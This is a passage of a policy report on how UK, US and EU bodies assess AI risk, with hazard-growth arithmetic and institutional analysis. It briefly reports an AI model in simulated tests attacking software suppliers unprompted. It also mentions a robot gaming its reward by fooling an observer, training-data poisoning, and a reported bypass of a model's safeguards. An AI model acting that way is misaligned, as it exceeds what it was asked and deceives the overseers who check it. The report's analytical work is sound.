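The four-year column is an extrapolation and deserves little weight. Even the observed values are uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. That is about a third of one doubling, so it hardly affects the comparison with the register. More seriously, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its estimates are least reliable for the newest models.

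The evidence on cyber capability points the same way but is harder to turn into a rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, showed models improving on AISI's cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. OpenAI first treated a new model as "High" risk for cyber security in February 2026, as a precaution, and placed GPT-6 Astra in the next category, "Critical", on 1 September. The move from "High" to "Critical" took seven months, less than half the interval between registers, and the 2026 edition came out in the middle of that period. Both classifications are OpenAI's judgements about its own products, not measurements of capability.

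AISI has also compared individual models in simulated tests, which The Next Web reported in September 2026. An early version of Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked software suppliers without being asked to in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 per cent. The more than fourfold increase reflects both what the models can do and what they are inclined to do, so it does not measure a rise in skill alone.

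### When the risk itself is growing

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose it starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* years:

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

Adding up the hazard over a period of *T* years gives h₀ · d · (2^(T/d) − 1) / ln 2. The chance that the event never happens in that time is *e* raised to minus this total, so the likelihood that it happens at least once, which is what the register scores, is:

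P(T) = 1 − exp[−h₀ · d · (2^(T/d) − 1) / ln 2]

The next table starts from an invented hazard of 0.05 per cent a year, or one chance in 2,000. The brackets after each result show its score in the register's likelihood bands.

| Hazard | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1% (1) | 0.25% (2) | 0.5% (2) |
| Doubles every two years | 0.14% (1) | 0.67% (2) | 4.4% (3) |
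| Doubles every year | 0.22% (2) | 2.2% (3) | 52% (5) |
| Doubles every six months | 0.54% (2) | 31% (5) | Almost 100% (5) |

Over two years, all four cases score 1 or 2, so an assessor who was wrong about the growth rate would be at most one band out. This is an advantage of the short period, but it also means that a two-year score gives little warning. The hazard that doubles every year looks almost as minor as the constant one over two years. It is nearly nine times as likely as the constant one to cause an emergency over five years, and about a hundred times as likely over ten.

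The error grows as an edition ages. After 18 months, a hazard that doubles every year is 2.8 times as large. Its likelihood over the next five years is then 6.1 per cent, which scores 4, but the published register still shows 2.2 per cent and a score of 3.

The inputs are illustrative, and the ten-year column shows how easily this kind of arithmetic can go wrong. The hazard that doubles annually reaches 51 per cent a year by year ten, but governments and companies would presumably have reacted long before then, or the growth would have slowed for some other reason. Over the 30 years in the US statute, the formula makes the event practically certain, but this follows from the assumed exponential growth and is not a forecast about AI.

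The hazard doesn't have to grow as fast as capability. An AI agent that can work for 16 hours is not necessarily 16 times as dangerous as one that can work for an hour. Defenders use better models too, developers may improve their containment, and some attacks depend on physical steps that software doesn't speed up. If the hazard doubled once for every three doublings in task length, AISI's doubling time of 4.2 months for task length would imply 12.6 months for the hazard, close to the one-year case in the table. The relationship could also be steeper, because companies are running more agents as well as better ones, or the hazard could stay low until models can complete a whole attack unaided and then rise sharply. Nobody has measured the relationship. Assuming no growth is also a choice, and it is hard to defend as neutral after the incidents of 2026.

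### Faster updates, triggers and multiple periods

The government's main remedy is to update the NSRA more often. The UK Government says that under the rolling process, officials reassess risks "as often as necessary" in response to new evidence or real emergencies. They ran one cycle of updates early in 2025 and began another that June. This deals fairly well with outdated scores inside government, but businesses have to wait for the published register, which comes out "at appropriate intervals".

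Frequent updates do not correct a wrong assumption about growth. Suppose a department measures today's hazard accurately every three months but always assumes that it will stay constant for five years. If the hazard is doubling every year, each five-year estimate will be too low by a factor of about nine. The department would be surprised each time it had to raise its estimate. The owner of an AI-related risk needs to state an expected growth rate along with the current likelihood, even if the rate is a rough guess that the expert panels then dispute.

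A trigger would start a reassessment when a specific event occurred, whatever the date of the next cycle. The UK Government already has a related trigger. It told the Covid-19 Inquiry that if an update substantially raises a risk's impact, officials make that risk a priority for national exercises. But that happens only after somebody has changed the assessment. A trigger tied to AI capability tests would act earlier. For example, once any model completed a simulated attack on water infrastructure without human help, the risk's owner could have 30 days to review the scenario.

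Officials would have to choose the test in advance, while they could still argue about it calmly, and would need access to models before release. The test would also have to be hard enough to measure the next few models. A trigger set at a METR horizon of 40 hours would be useless at present, because METR could not reliably tell whether a model had reached it. Serious incidents should also count as triggers, so that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would lead to a review of the relevant entries within weeks. A trigger should prompt officials to review the evidence without automatically raising the score, since a model's success in a simulation is weak evidence of how often anyone will attempt the real attack.

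Publishing likelihoods for several periods side by side would do the most to show whether a risk is growing. The World Economic Forum already ranks global risks over both two and ten years. If the register gave two- and five-year likelihoods for every cyber risk, readers could see whether the five-year figure was about two and a half times the two-year figure, as it would be for a small constant risk, or ten times. They could also compare attacks with accidents over the same period. Risk owners would have more work, and the five-year figures for attacks would be less certain, as officials keep that period short because they distrust longer forecasts. The register could show this uncertainty by giving a wide range.

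Ten-year likelihoods for AI are probably not worth publishing. In the table above, they range from 0.5 per cent to near certainty depending only on the growth rate, which is too wide a range for planners to use. The scenarios in the CRA are a better tool for looking ten years ahead, if officials revise the AI entry more than once in a Parliament.

The method could change soon. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how the NSRA works, partly to allow for several scenarios per risk, and will start applying the lessons in 2027. Officials have also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot of the Academy's preparedness approach. A preparedness score needs no assessment period, but it would still need regular updates because plans for containing AI agents might stop working within a year as the agents improve.

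## Who assesses AI risk and how safety institutes supply evidence

In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models, while lead departments own and score the risks. If officials reviewed a risk whenever a model passed a particular test, the lead department would have to act on AISI's result. The government has published more about what each body does than about what information they share with one another.

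### The division of work in the UK

The Cabinet Office's COBR Directorate, named after the government's emergency committee, oversees the whole system, monitors changes in risk and chooses which risks to prioritise. The Cabinet Office formed it in 2025 by merging the crisis management unit with the team responsible for long-term resilience. The directorate covers every kind of emergency, so it depends on other bodies for specialist knowledge of AI.

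Each lead department looks for new risks in its own policy area. When it writes a scenario, it may consult its chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, infrastructure companies and outside academics, according to the older method paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. That paper predates AISI. In its passage on expert challenge, the UK Government guide to the 2026 register mentions experts within government but doesn't name AISI.

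AISI is part of DSIT, the science department. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that it focuses on cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and AI systems that act autonomously. The NCSC knows more than AISI about attackers and the organisations they target. The Government Office for Science contributes methods and outside expertise. In 2026 it supported the first dedicated team to challenge the National Capabilities Assessment, the government's internal check on whether 23 response capabilities could cope with worst-case scenarios.

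DSIT's Central AI Risk Function is meant to get the evidence to the departments that need it. Saqib Bhatti, then a technology minister, said in February 2024 that the function keeps the AI risk register, assesses the risks and identifies their owners across government. According to an answer on Parallel Parliament, the department promised to start publishing the register that spring. In December a peer asked whether and when the government would introduce the register, and Lord Vallance replied by describing the function's duties.

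### One finding, from test to ministers

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and could compare the model with earlier ones because it had run the same cyber tests since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours.

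The finding reached ministers quickly. On 15 April 2026, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Jarvis warned business leaders in the open letter *AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* notes that the letter cited AISI's tests. The head of the NCSC published his own letter in the Financial Times at the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). A week later, Jarvis asked leading AI companies to help build automated defences for critical networks, according to a UK government announcement.

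Ofcom, the communications regulator, also passed the finding on in its *Letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security implications*, but described it differently from the ministers. Digital Watch reports that the ministers' letter called Mythos "substantially more capable", whereas Ofcom wrote "incrementally more capable", followed by "a clear escalation". AISI's account could support either phrase, because AISI found continued improvement on isolated hacking exercises and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. A risk owner who read only one letter could easily have misjudged the size of the change.

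| Step | Who takes it | Public evidence for the Mythos finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gives early access | Anthropic | Documented, though not the terms |
| Tests the model and publishes results | AISI | Documented |
| Advises ministers privately | AISI, DSIT or the NCSC | Presumed, since the ministers' letter cites the tests |
| Warns businesses and operators | Ministers, the NCSC and Ofcom | Documented |
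| Reviews the scenarios the finding affects | Lead departments | Presumed from the general rule on chronic risks |
| Challenges the revised assessment | Expert panels | Presumed from the general method |
| Changes a score in the NSRA | Lead department and Cabinet Office | Unknown |

The new register came out three months after the letters. Some risk owners probably considered Mythos, but the government's guide doesn't cite AISI's tests as a reason for any of the new cyber entries.

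Ministers can hear about AI risks without the register. In April 2023 the head of GCHQ and the government's chief scientific adviser briefed the Cabinet on them, according to TransportXtra's *Ministers seek to identify safe pathway on AI* (2023). AISI also wrote directly to the Prime Minister in November 2026. Direct advice is a good way to get a minister's attention, but it doesn't give a hospital or council a scenario to plan for.

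### Why a test result is not a risk score

AISI measured how often Mythos completed an attack when a person had told it to attack and had given it access to the network. A register score needs the chance that a sufficiently damaging attack happens in the UK within two years. As a simple model, suppose there are *n* serious attempts in that time. Each has a chance *s* of getting past the target's defences, and each successful break-in has a chance *v* of doing as much harm as the register's scenario. If the attempts are independent, the likelihood is:

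P = 1 − (1 − s·v)ⁿ

AISI's result is evidence about *s*, but not a direct estimate of it. Three successes in ten attempts are statistically consistent with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. However, the test may understate the model's ability, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and expects that a higher limit would improve the results.

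The values in this table are invented, but none of them conflicts with AISI's result.

| Serious attempts in two years | Chance of success against real defences | Chance that a success causes severe harm | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 46% | 5 |
| 20 | 3% | 10% | 5.8% | 4 |
| 5 | 3% | 10% | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 | 3% | 1% | 0.6% | 2 |
| 5 | 3% | 1% | 0.15% | 1 |

So a risk owner could accept everything AISI reported and still defend any score on the scale.

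Several bodies have to supply the missing numbers. Intelligence agencies are the best source on who would attack, although this also depends on who can obtain the model. A model available only to a few vetted companies adds few attempted attacks until somebody releases a comparable one more widely. To measure defences, the Cabinet Office is working with the NCSC and lead departments on an index of cyber resilience for critical infrastructure, and planned a pilot for 2026. AISI also intends to test models against networks with active monitoring and incident response. Data on exposure would come mostly from departments and companies, which should know, for example, how many hospitals would lose their records if one supplier failed.

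A general finding may be of little use to the owner of a particular risk, such as the register's scenario of a cyber attack on a water company. That owner would need to know how well a model can attack industrial controls. Mythos failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the simulated network, so AISI learned little about this ability.

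In February 2026 an MP asked the government how adequate it considered current risk modelling for frontier AI. Narayan replied that AISI's role includes making the evaluation of AI risk more rigorous and reliable, but he did not say whether the modelling was adequate.

### Access and remit in the United States and the European Union

AISI relies on developers to let it test models before release. This arrangement is fragile, and Trump's request in September 2026 interrupted British access for a time. American testers have also relied on agreements with companies. The nearest US equivalent to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced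 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), the central role in assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to build a classified process for measuring those capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", but must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a say in the overall design but does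 not list it among the advisers on which models are covered.

Developers can volunteer a covered model for government testing for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The NSA can classify a model without its developer's consent, and in that sense companies cannot opt out of the agency's benchmarking, as Breaking Defense (2026) argued. But the order explicitly creates no licensing or pre-approval requirement. If a developer refuses early access, the NSA may have to wait until the model is available to others.

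The Congressional Research Service warned that developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the dangers. Officials had until 1 August to set the threshold. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that the White House later said they had met this deadline but disclosed neither the contents nor the reviewers. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, a newsletter, reports that the framework excludes models that anyone can download. If so, it leaves out the models that are hardest to withdraw once a danger is found.

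Companies may also feel that their cooperation is not fully voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to disable them for all customers. Coleman writes that Amazon had reportedly shown officials how to get around one model's safeguards. Anthropic agreed to stronger filters, and one of the models was back in general use on 1 July. The government acted on evidence much faster than any risk register could have led it to, and without first estimating a national likelihood.

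Homeland Security's part in the order is mostly defensive. Through CISA, it must issue security directives to civilian agencies and make tools available to organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities. It also works with the Treasury and the NSA on a clearinghouse for software flaws, which officials had scaled back by mid-August. The NSA measures capability and CISA knows something about exposure, but the order assigns nobody to combine the two into an estimate of national risk. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. A Senate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would make NSA review compulsory, which would solve the access problem but not the lack of coordination.

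In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that refuses. These powers are much stronger than AISI's, but the office uses them to check compliance with the Act. National governments still have to work out how a dangerous model would affect their own hospitals and power grids.

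The three bodies also belong to an international network of institutes, which ten members launched in November 2024. Members run joint tests to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. The tests make it easier for one government to rely on another's findings, but the network cannot force a developer to hand over a model or force a member to share a classified result.

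Governments have also changed what the institutes look for. In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus. Biased data and job losses are two of the three vulnerabilities in the Chronic Risks Analysis entry on AI, so officials must now find most of their evidence on both elsewhere. The American center dropped "safety" from its name a few months later. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider American shift from making AI follow human values to protecting systems from attack. Under the 2026 order, officials set the threshold for a covered model by its cyber capabilities alone, so a model would not meet it by being unusually good at biology or at evading its operators.

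### When a finding concerns several departments

Suppose AISI found that a model could reliably exploit a program that hospitals, water companies, police forces and banks all use. Under the UK Government's 2023 list, the health department, the environment department, the Home Office and the Treasury would each be responsible for part of the resulting risk in England. DSIT would have the best contacts with the model's developer but would be responsible for few of the services at risk. When an emergency has no obvious lead department, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on which to choose and coordinates the response until then. An assessment made before any emergency is less urgent, and each department could reasonably wait for another to start.

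DSIT's chain of responsibility is also hard to follow from outside. When an MP asked in December 2025 who its chief risk officer for national security was, Narayan (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, named nobody. He said that the department's senior leaders receive regular reports on its risks, which an audit committee scrutinises. This is a normal way to manage risks inside a department, but it is still unclear who makes sure that the health department acts on an AISI finding.

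Ministers address divided ownership mainly by having the Cabinet Office share the lead on the gravest risks. The UK Government told the Covid-19 Inquiry that it would keep lead departments because they have the expertise and the relationships with their sectors, and that duplicating their work at the centre could cause confusion. This is persuasive for a power cut, where the energy department knows the companies involved, but with AI, the expertise on models and the relationships with affected services are in different departments. The shared lead applies to risks in the NSRA, where AI has no known entry of its own.

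The Cabinet Office is setting up independent panels to examine preparedness for the most serious risks, and ran a pilot in December 2025. The panels could ask each department what it had done with AISI's findings. The COBR Directorate could instead routinely send every major AISI evaluation to the owners of the relevant risks and record whether they changed a score, and why. Officials would then know whether anyone had used the evidence, even if the scores stayed secret.

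## The US assessment of global catastrophic risk

The US assessment of global catastrophic risk has a separate entry for AI, as it does for nuclear war and pandemics, but the AI entry gives no figure for likelihood. Congress ordered the assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, and RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security.

### What the Act requires

Congress passed the Act with support from both parties, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* (2024). The Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change,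 and threats from "emerging technologies".

The Act does not name AI. RAND's researchers took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. Whoever prepares the next assessment could choose a different technology, so AI is less certain to be included than nuclear war.

The Act assigns the duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who must consult 16 listed departments and offices, including the Pentagon, NASA and the Commerce Department. It gives the Secretary no new powers except to coordinate this work, and it places no requirements on AI companies. In July 2022, the House Rules Committee (2022) published a draft that would have made the President responsible, with support from a committee of agencies. Giving the job to one department may have made the work easier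 for the White House to ignore.

The U.S. Code set a deadline of 23 December 2023 for the first assessment and requires another every ten years. Each must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately, and a forecast of how the risk will change over the next ten years. Congress asked for estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible". RAND announced its study in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline. The next assessment is due by December 2033.

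The Act also requires Homeland Security to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which describes how federal agencies work together in an emergency. The annex must set out a strategy for keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe, covering food, water, shelter, basic communications, health services and public safety. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces cannot help much.

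FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and Congress must receive a report within a year of the exercise. But the U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex itself, so if officials never write it, neither of the other deadlines takes effect.

### How RAND compared the six hazards

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research found through keyword searches. Unlike an intelligence threat assessment, it uses no secret material. Its findings do not necessarily represent Homeland Security's views.

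The assessment covers four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings. Its lowest band for deaths, "millions or fewer", would include almost every risk on the UK matrix. Its highest is "billions or more", so it can distinguish between disasters that would all score 5 in the UK.

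The US assessment also counts harm that builds up slowly, such as a collapse caused by years of putting AI into critical infrastructure. It can therefore cover sudden and gradual AI risks together, without the British division between acute and chronic risks.

| Hazard | Gravest consequences | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens other catastrophes; destabilises society and infrastructure; may disempower people | Deeply uncertain, no figure | Few data, little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
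| Asteroid or comet impact | Possible human extinction | 3 km object: about once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions killed directly, billions indirectly; possible extinction | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Increasing |
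| Severe climate change | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Warming above 4°C: under 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Severe pandemic | Mass illness and death, economic and social disruption | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcano | Damage to ecosystems, then deaths and instability | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, unclear when and where | Constant |

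The likelihoods are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Over the Act's 30 years, a supereruption has a chance of about 0.2 per cent and a 3 km impact has a chance of about three in a million. The highest nuclear estimate, if spread evenly over a century, would imply a chance of about 38 per cent over 30 years. The nuclear estimates range across all five likelihood bands on the UK scale.

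The study's key findings do not include a cumulative 30-year figure, although the Act asks for one. Willis and colleagues concluded that, for four of the six hazards, nobody can reliably assess the chance of global catastrophe, so any total would have meant little.

The US assessment gives its forecast for the next decade mostly in words rather than numbers. Its table lists the risk from AI as "increasing", but elsewhere it states that the change cannot be determined with any confidence. These statements are compatible if wider use of AI is expected to raise the risk by an unknown amount. The assessment adds that international agreement and safer technology could reduce the risk.

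The researchers do not rank the hazards, partly because a ranking would depend on ethics. They discuss the argument that up to 80 trillion people might live in the future if humanity survives, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save up to 80 million lives on average. On this view, extinction risks would dominate any ranking, however unlikely they were. Critics object that this reasoning sacrifices people alive today, and that talk of AI catastrophe diverts attention from harms such as biased decisions. The researchers designed their framework so that people on either side of this dispute could use it.

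### Five routes from AI to catastrophe

The assessment's AI chapter mostly describes how AI could worsen other dangers, because AI has no physical force of its own. People could use it to cause harm, or it could fail in ways that are hard to notice and correct. Some failures come from a badly specified goal. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a robot whenever a human observer thought it had grasped a ball. The robot learned to fool the observer by holding its hand between the camera and the ball. AI can also fail when conditions differ from those in its training, or when someone tampers with it. In one study, corrupting 0.1 per cent of the training data was enough for an effective attack.

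**Nuclear war.** Willis and colleagues consider it least likely that an AI system would set off a weapon by itself. They think faulty AI is much more likely to give a leader a false warning of incoming enemy missiles. A government might also start a war because it overestimated AI's ability to find and destroy all of a rival's weapons in a first strike.

AI could help someone design a pathogen that causes a pandemic. The chapter's main example is an experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity, and the model then designed new chemical weapons. This is weak evidence about pandemics, because chemical weapons don't spread between people. The chapter also acknowledges that an attacker would still have to make the chemical.

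**Environmental damage.** A system that maximises farm output could speed up deforestation if nobody told it that forests have value. The researchers judge that AI is about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as people are without it, and they already consider that likelihood high. They also cite an estimate that training one model emitted about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly what 55 people emit in a year. Training would therefore matter to the climate only on a vastly larger scale.

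**Disruption of society, the economy and infrastructure.** In 2012 a fault in new software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day. Banks that rely on AI for fast decisions could suffer larger losses before anyone intervened. Attackers could also send households fake discount offers that shift electricity use into peak hours and overload the grid. Whether such a failure became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and connected the systems were than on how advanced the AI was.

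In the **human disempowerment** scenario, AI becomes so capable that people can no longer understand or resist it. The researchers found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years, and said its likelihood over a century was unknowable. They described accounts of how it would lead to catastrophe as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

That description looks outdated after the attack on Hugging Face and AISI's letter to the British Prime Minister. But the researchers also asked what a highly capable system would have to do to cause a global catastrophe, which the incidents of 2026 don't show.

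### Why AI has no probability

The researchers had two general reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. The evidence is thin for several hazards, and they doubted that asking experts for estimates would help with new or poorly understood ones. They also thought a single number for each hazard would hide how different the causes are. The chance of an asteroid impact is estimated from observation and physics, while the chance of nuclear war depends on people's future decisions.

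The chapter calls the risk from AI "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main causes interact, which probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. Much of the danger from AI also comes through hazards such as nuclear war, whose own likelihood is unknown.

These are good reasons not to publish a single precise figure, but weaker reasons not to publish a range, because the table's nuclear entry gives a range of published estimates despite similar uncertainty. The AI chapter cites comparable estimates. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. An earlier survey, with slightly different questions, produced a figure of 2 per cent. Willis and colleagues treat these answers as a guide to opinion in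 the field and leave them out of the summary table.

The researchers do make informal judgements of likelihood, though. They write that there is "inadequate evidence" that AI's effects on other risks would lead to global catastrophe within 30 years. A busy official could easily read this as a low probability, but the researchers warn in a footnote about their confidence ratings that low confidence does not mean low probability.

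### Whether AI counts twice

The study covers AI's effect on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change both in the AI chapter and in the chapters on those hazards. This overlap causes no double counting, because the researchers never add the risks together. Anyone producing the cumulative estimate that the Act requires would have to decide which hazard to count each AI-related disaster under.

Suppose that, over 30 years, nuclear war has a 4 per cent chance, of which 1 percentage point comes from AI, and a severe pandemic has a 5 per cent chance, of which 2 points come from AI. AI also has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by some other route. These figures are invented, and adding them is roughly right because they are small.

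| Method | Nuclear war | Pandemic | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count by type of disaster | 4% | 5% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Count by cause | 3% | 3% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| Count AI's share twice | 4% | 5% | 3.5% | 12.5% |

The first two methods are both valid and give the same total, but AI ranks last under one and first under the other. An emergency planner should count by type of disaster, because the cause makes little difference to the response, while an official deciding how strictly to regulate AI should count by cause.

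On balance, AI could reduce the risk from some hazards. The researchers recommend weighing its benefits against its harms. For example, AI that speeds up vaccine development might save more people from pandemics than its misuse kills.

One chart in the study partly separates the two kinds of AI risk by plotting "AI's effects on existing risks" apart from "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a broadly capable but misaligned system. The main table puts both in one row. Splitting that row would have been more useful, because the agencies responsible for nuclear weapons and public health could act on AI's effects in their own fields, while another body handled the remaining risk.

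### Recommendations and the missing response plan

Willis and colleagues list several ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely: building safer systems, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring AI after release and retaining the ability to withdraw it. They also list a pause in development until safety protocols exist, but present it as the position of people who consider the risk too great. The existing measures they cite include President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

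The researchers list only ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, with none to reduce its severity. They mark response and recovery "not applicable" because AI could cause harm in too many unknown ways. This goes too far. Their own chapter describes an AI-related power failure, and their framework includes a worked example of preparing for a blackout caused by a solar storm, with spare transformers, local grids and stocks of food. The same preparations would help if AI caused the blackout. Response is also the main subject of the strategy that Congress ordered.

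For all six hazards, the study recommends more research, more international cooperation and regular use of risk assessments in government. It advises countries to develop plans when an assessment has "adequate evidence" behind it. By that standard, governments would research AI risk before planning for it. The study softens this advice by also recommending strategies for uncertainty that research cannot remove, but a department short of money could easily use the evidence condition to justify waiting.

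### What the government did next

The duty to write the annex is still law, and it appears in PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*, an online copy of the provision updated on 22 September 2026. The *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), which FEMA published three months after the Act became law, was an obvious place for the annex. It is unclear whether officials have written the annex.

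FEMA is running a large exercise that resembles what the Act requires. According to Legis1, National Level Exercise 2026 began in April 2026 and will end in 2027. Participants, including the state of Colorado, practise dealing with damage from cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. The stated aims are to test national preparedness and support presidential memorandums and the administration's priorities. The exercise would not satisfy the Act without an annex to test. Its scenario involves an international terrorist organisation, so it also omits the problem of stopping an AI system that no attacker controls.

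FEMA has lost much of the staff it would need for this work. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that more than 4,300 employees left in the 2025 fiscal year, 55 per cent more than the year before. FEMA also withdrew its strategic plan in 2025 and has no overall direction to guide its staffing.

Proposals to reform the agency could make the annex harder to write. The Congressional Research Service reports that a council appointed by Trump made its final recommendations in May 2026, and that both the council and a bill in Congress would give the states more of the work of emergency management. That may suit floods and storms, which usually leave most of the country able to help, but under the Act, planners must assume a catastrophe in which the states can barely function.

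## AI in national security strategies and intelligence threat assessments

RAND's study for Congress treats AI as a hazard, but security strategies and intelligence assessments more often treat it as an advantage that a country must gain before its rivals do. Ministers and intelligence agencies also mention AI's dangers, usually more briefly. They give no scores, so readers have to infer from other signs how important they consider AI.

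### Ranking without a matrix

In the March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the order of topics, the space each gets, the lists of named priorities and the actors the agencies blame give conflicting indications of how they view AI.

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) put AI in the second chapter of its threat assessment, after threats to American territory and before war, space, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. Despite this early placement, AI gets about one page out of 33, roughly half as much as weapons of mass destruction. The agencies also leave it out of their six "top concerns" for the coming year, which are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. The only rival they name in the AI section is China.

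The list of top concerns is probably the best guide to the agencies' priorities, because they had to choose what to leave out. The list gives little support to the headline of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The order of topics is weaker evidence, and in 2024 the agencies warned that it did not necessarily indicate importance. They have since dropped the warning, but the only order described in the 2026 foreword is threats to the homeland first, then the rest by type and region. Length can also mislead, since a passage may be short because the details are secret.

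Strategies offer one more sign, which threat assessments lack: how much money the government promises.

### Three British documents

The UK published the Integrated Review Refresh in March 2023, and the Strategic Defence Review and National Security Strategy in June 2025. According to the Hoover Institution, John Bew, a foreign policy adviser to four administrations, wrote the Refresh and led production of the National Security Strategy. This may partly explain why both documents present AI above all as a source of national advantage.

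The UK's Integrated Review Refresh 2023 made AI one of five priority technologies and called China an "epoch-defining" challenge, but climate change and the loss of nature remained the first thematic priority. It also announced a taskforce to help Britain get ahead in building and adopting foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Within eight months the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which now supplies much of the government's evidence on the risk of losing control of AI.

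The Strategic Defence Review, written by outside experts, treats AI mainly as military equipment. It calls for "greater use of autonomy and Artificial Intelligence" in the armed forces and names Russia as the most acute threat. One result is a planned network that will use AI to help commanders choose targets. Because the review covers defence, an accident in a civilian AI laboratory is largely outside its scope.

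The UK Government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) treats AI as a prize, a weapon and a source of risk, but most clearly as a prize. Ministers wrote that the frontrunners in technology could achieve "technological predominance", especially if they secured a "first-adopter advantage" in fields such as transformative AI, a term usually applied to AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They included AI-enhanced weapons in a passage about technologies that attackers could use. In the section on resilience, they promised measures to prepare for risks that emerge from technology, "such as in the fields of AI or biology". They did not mention AI escaping human control.

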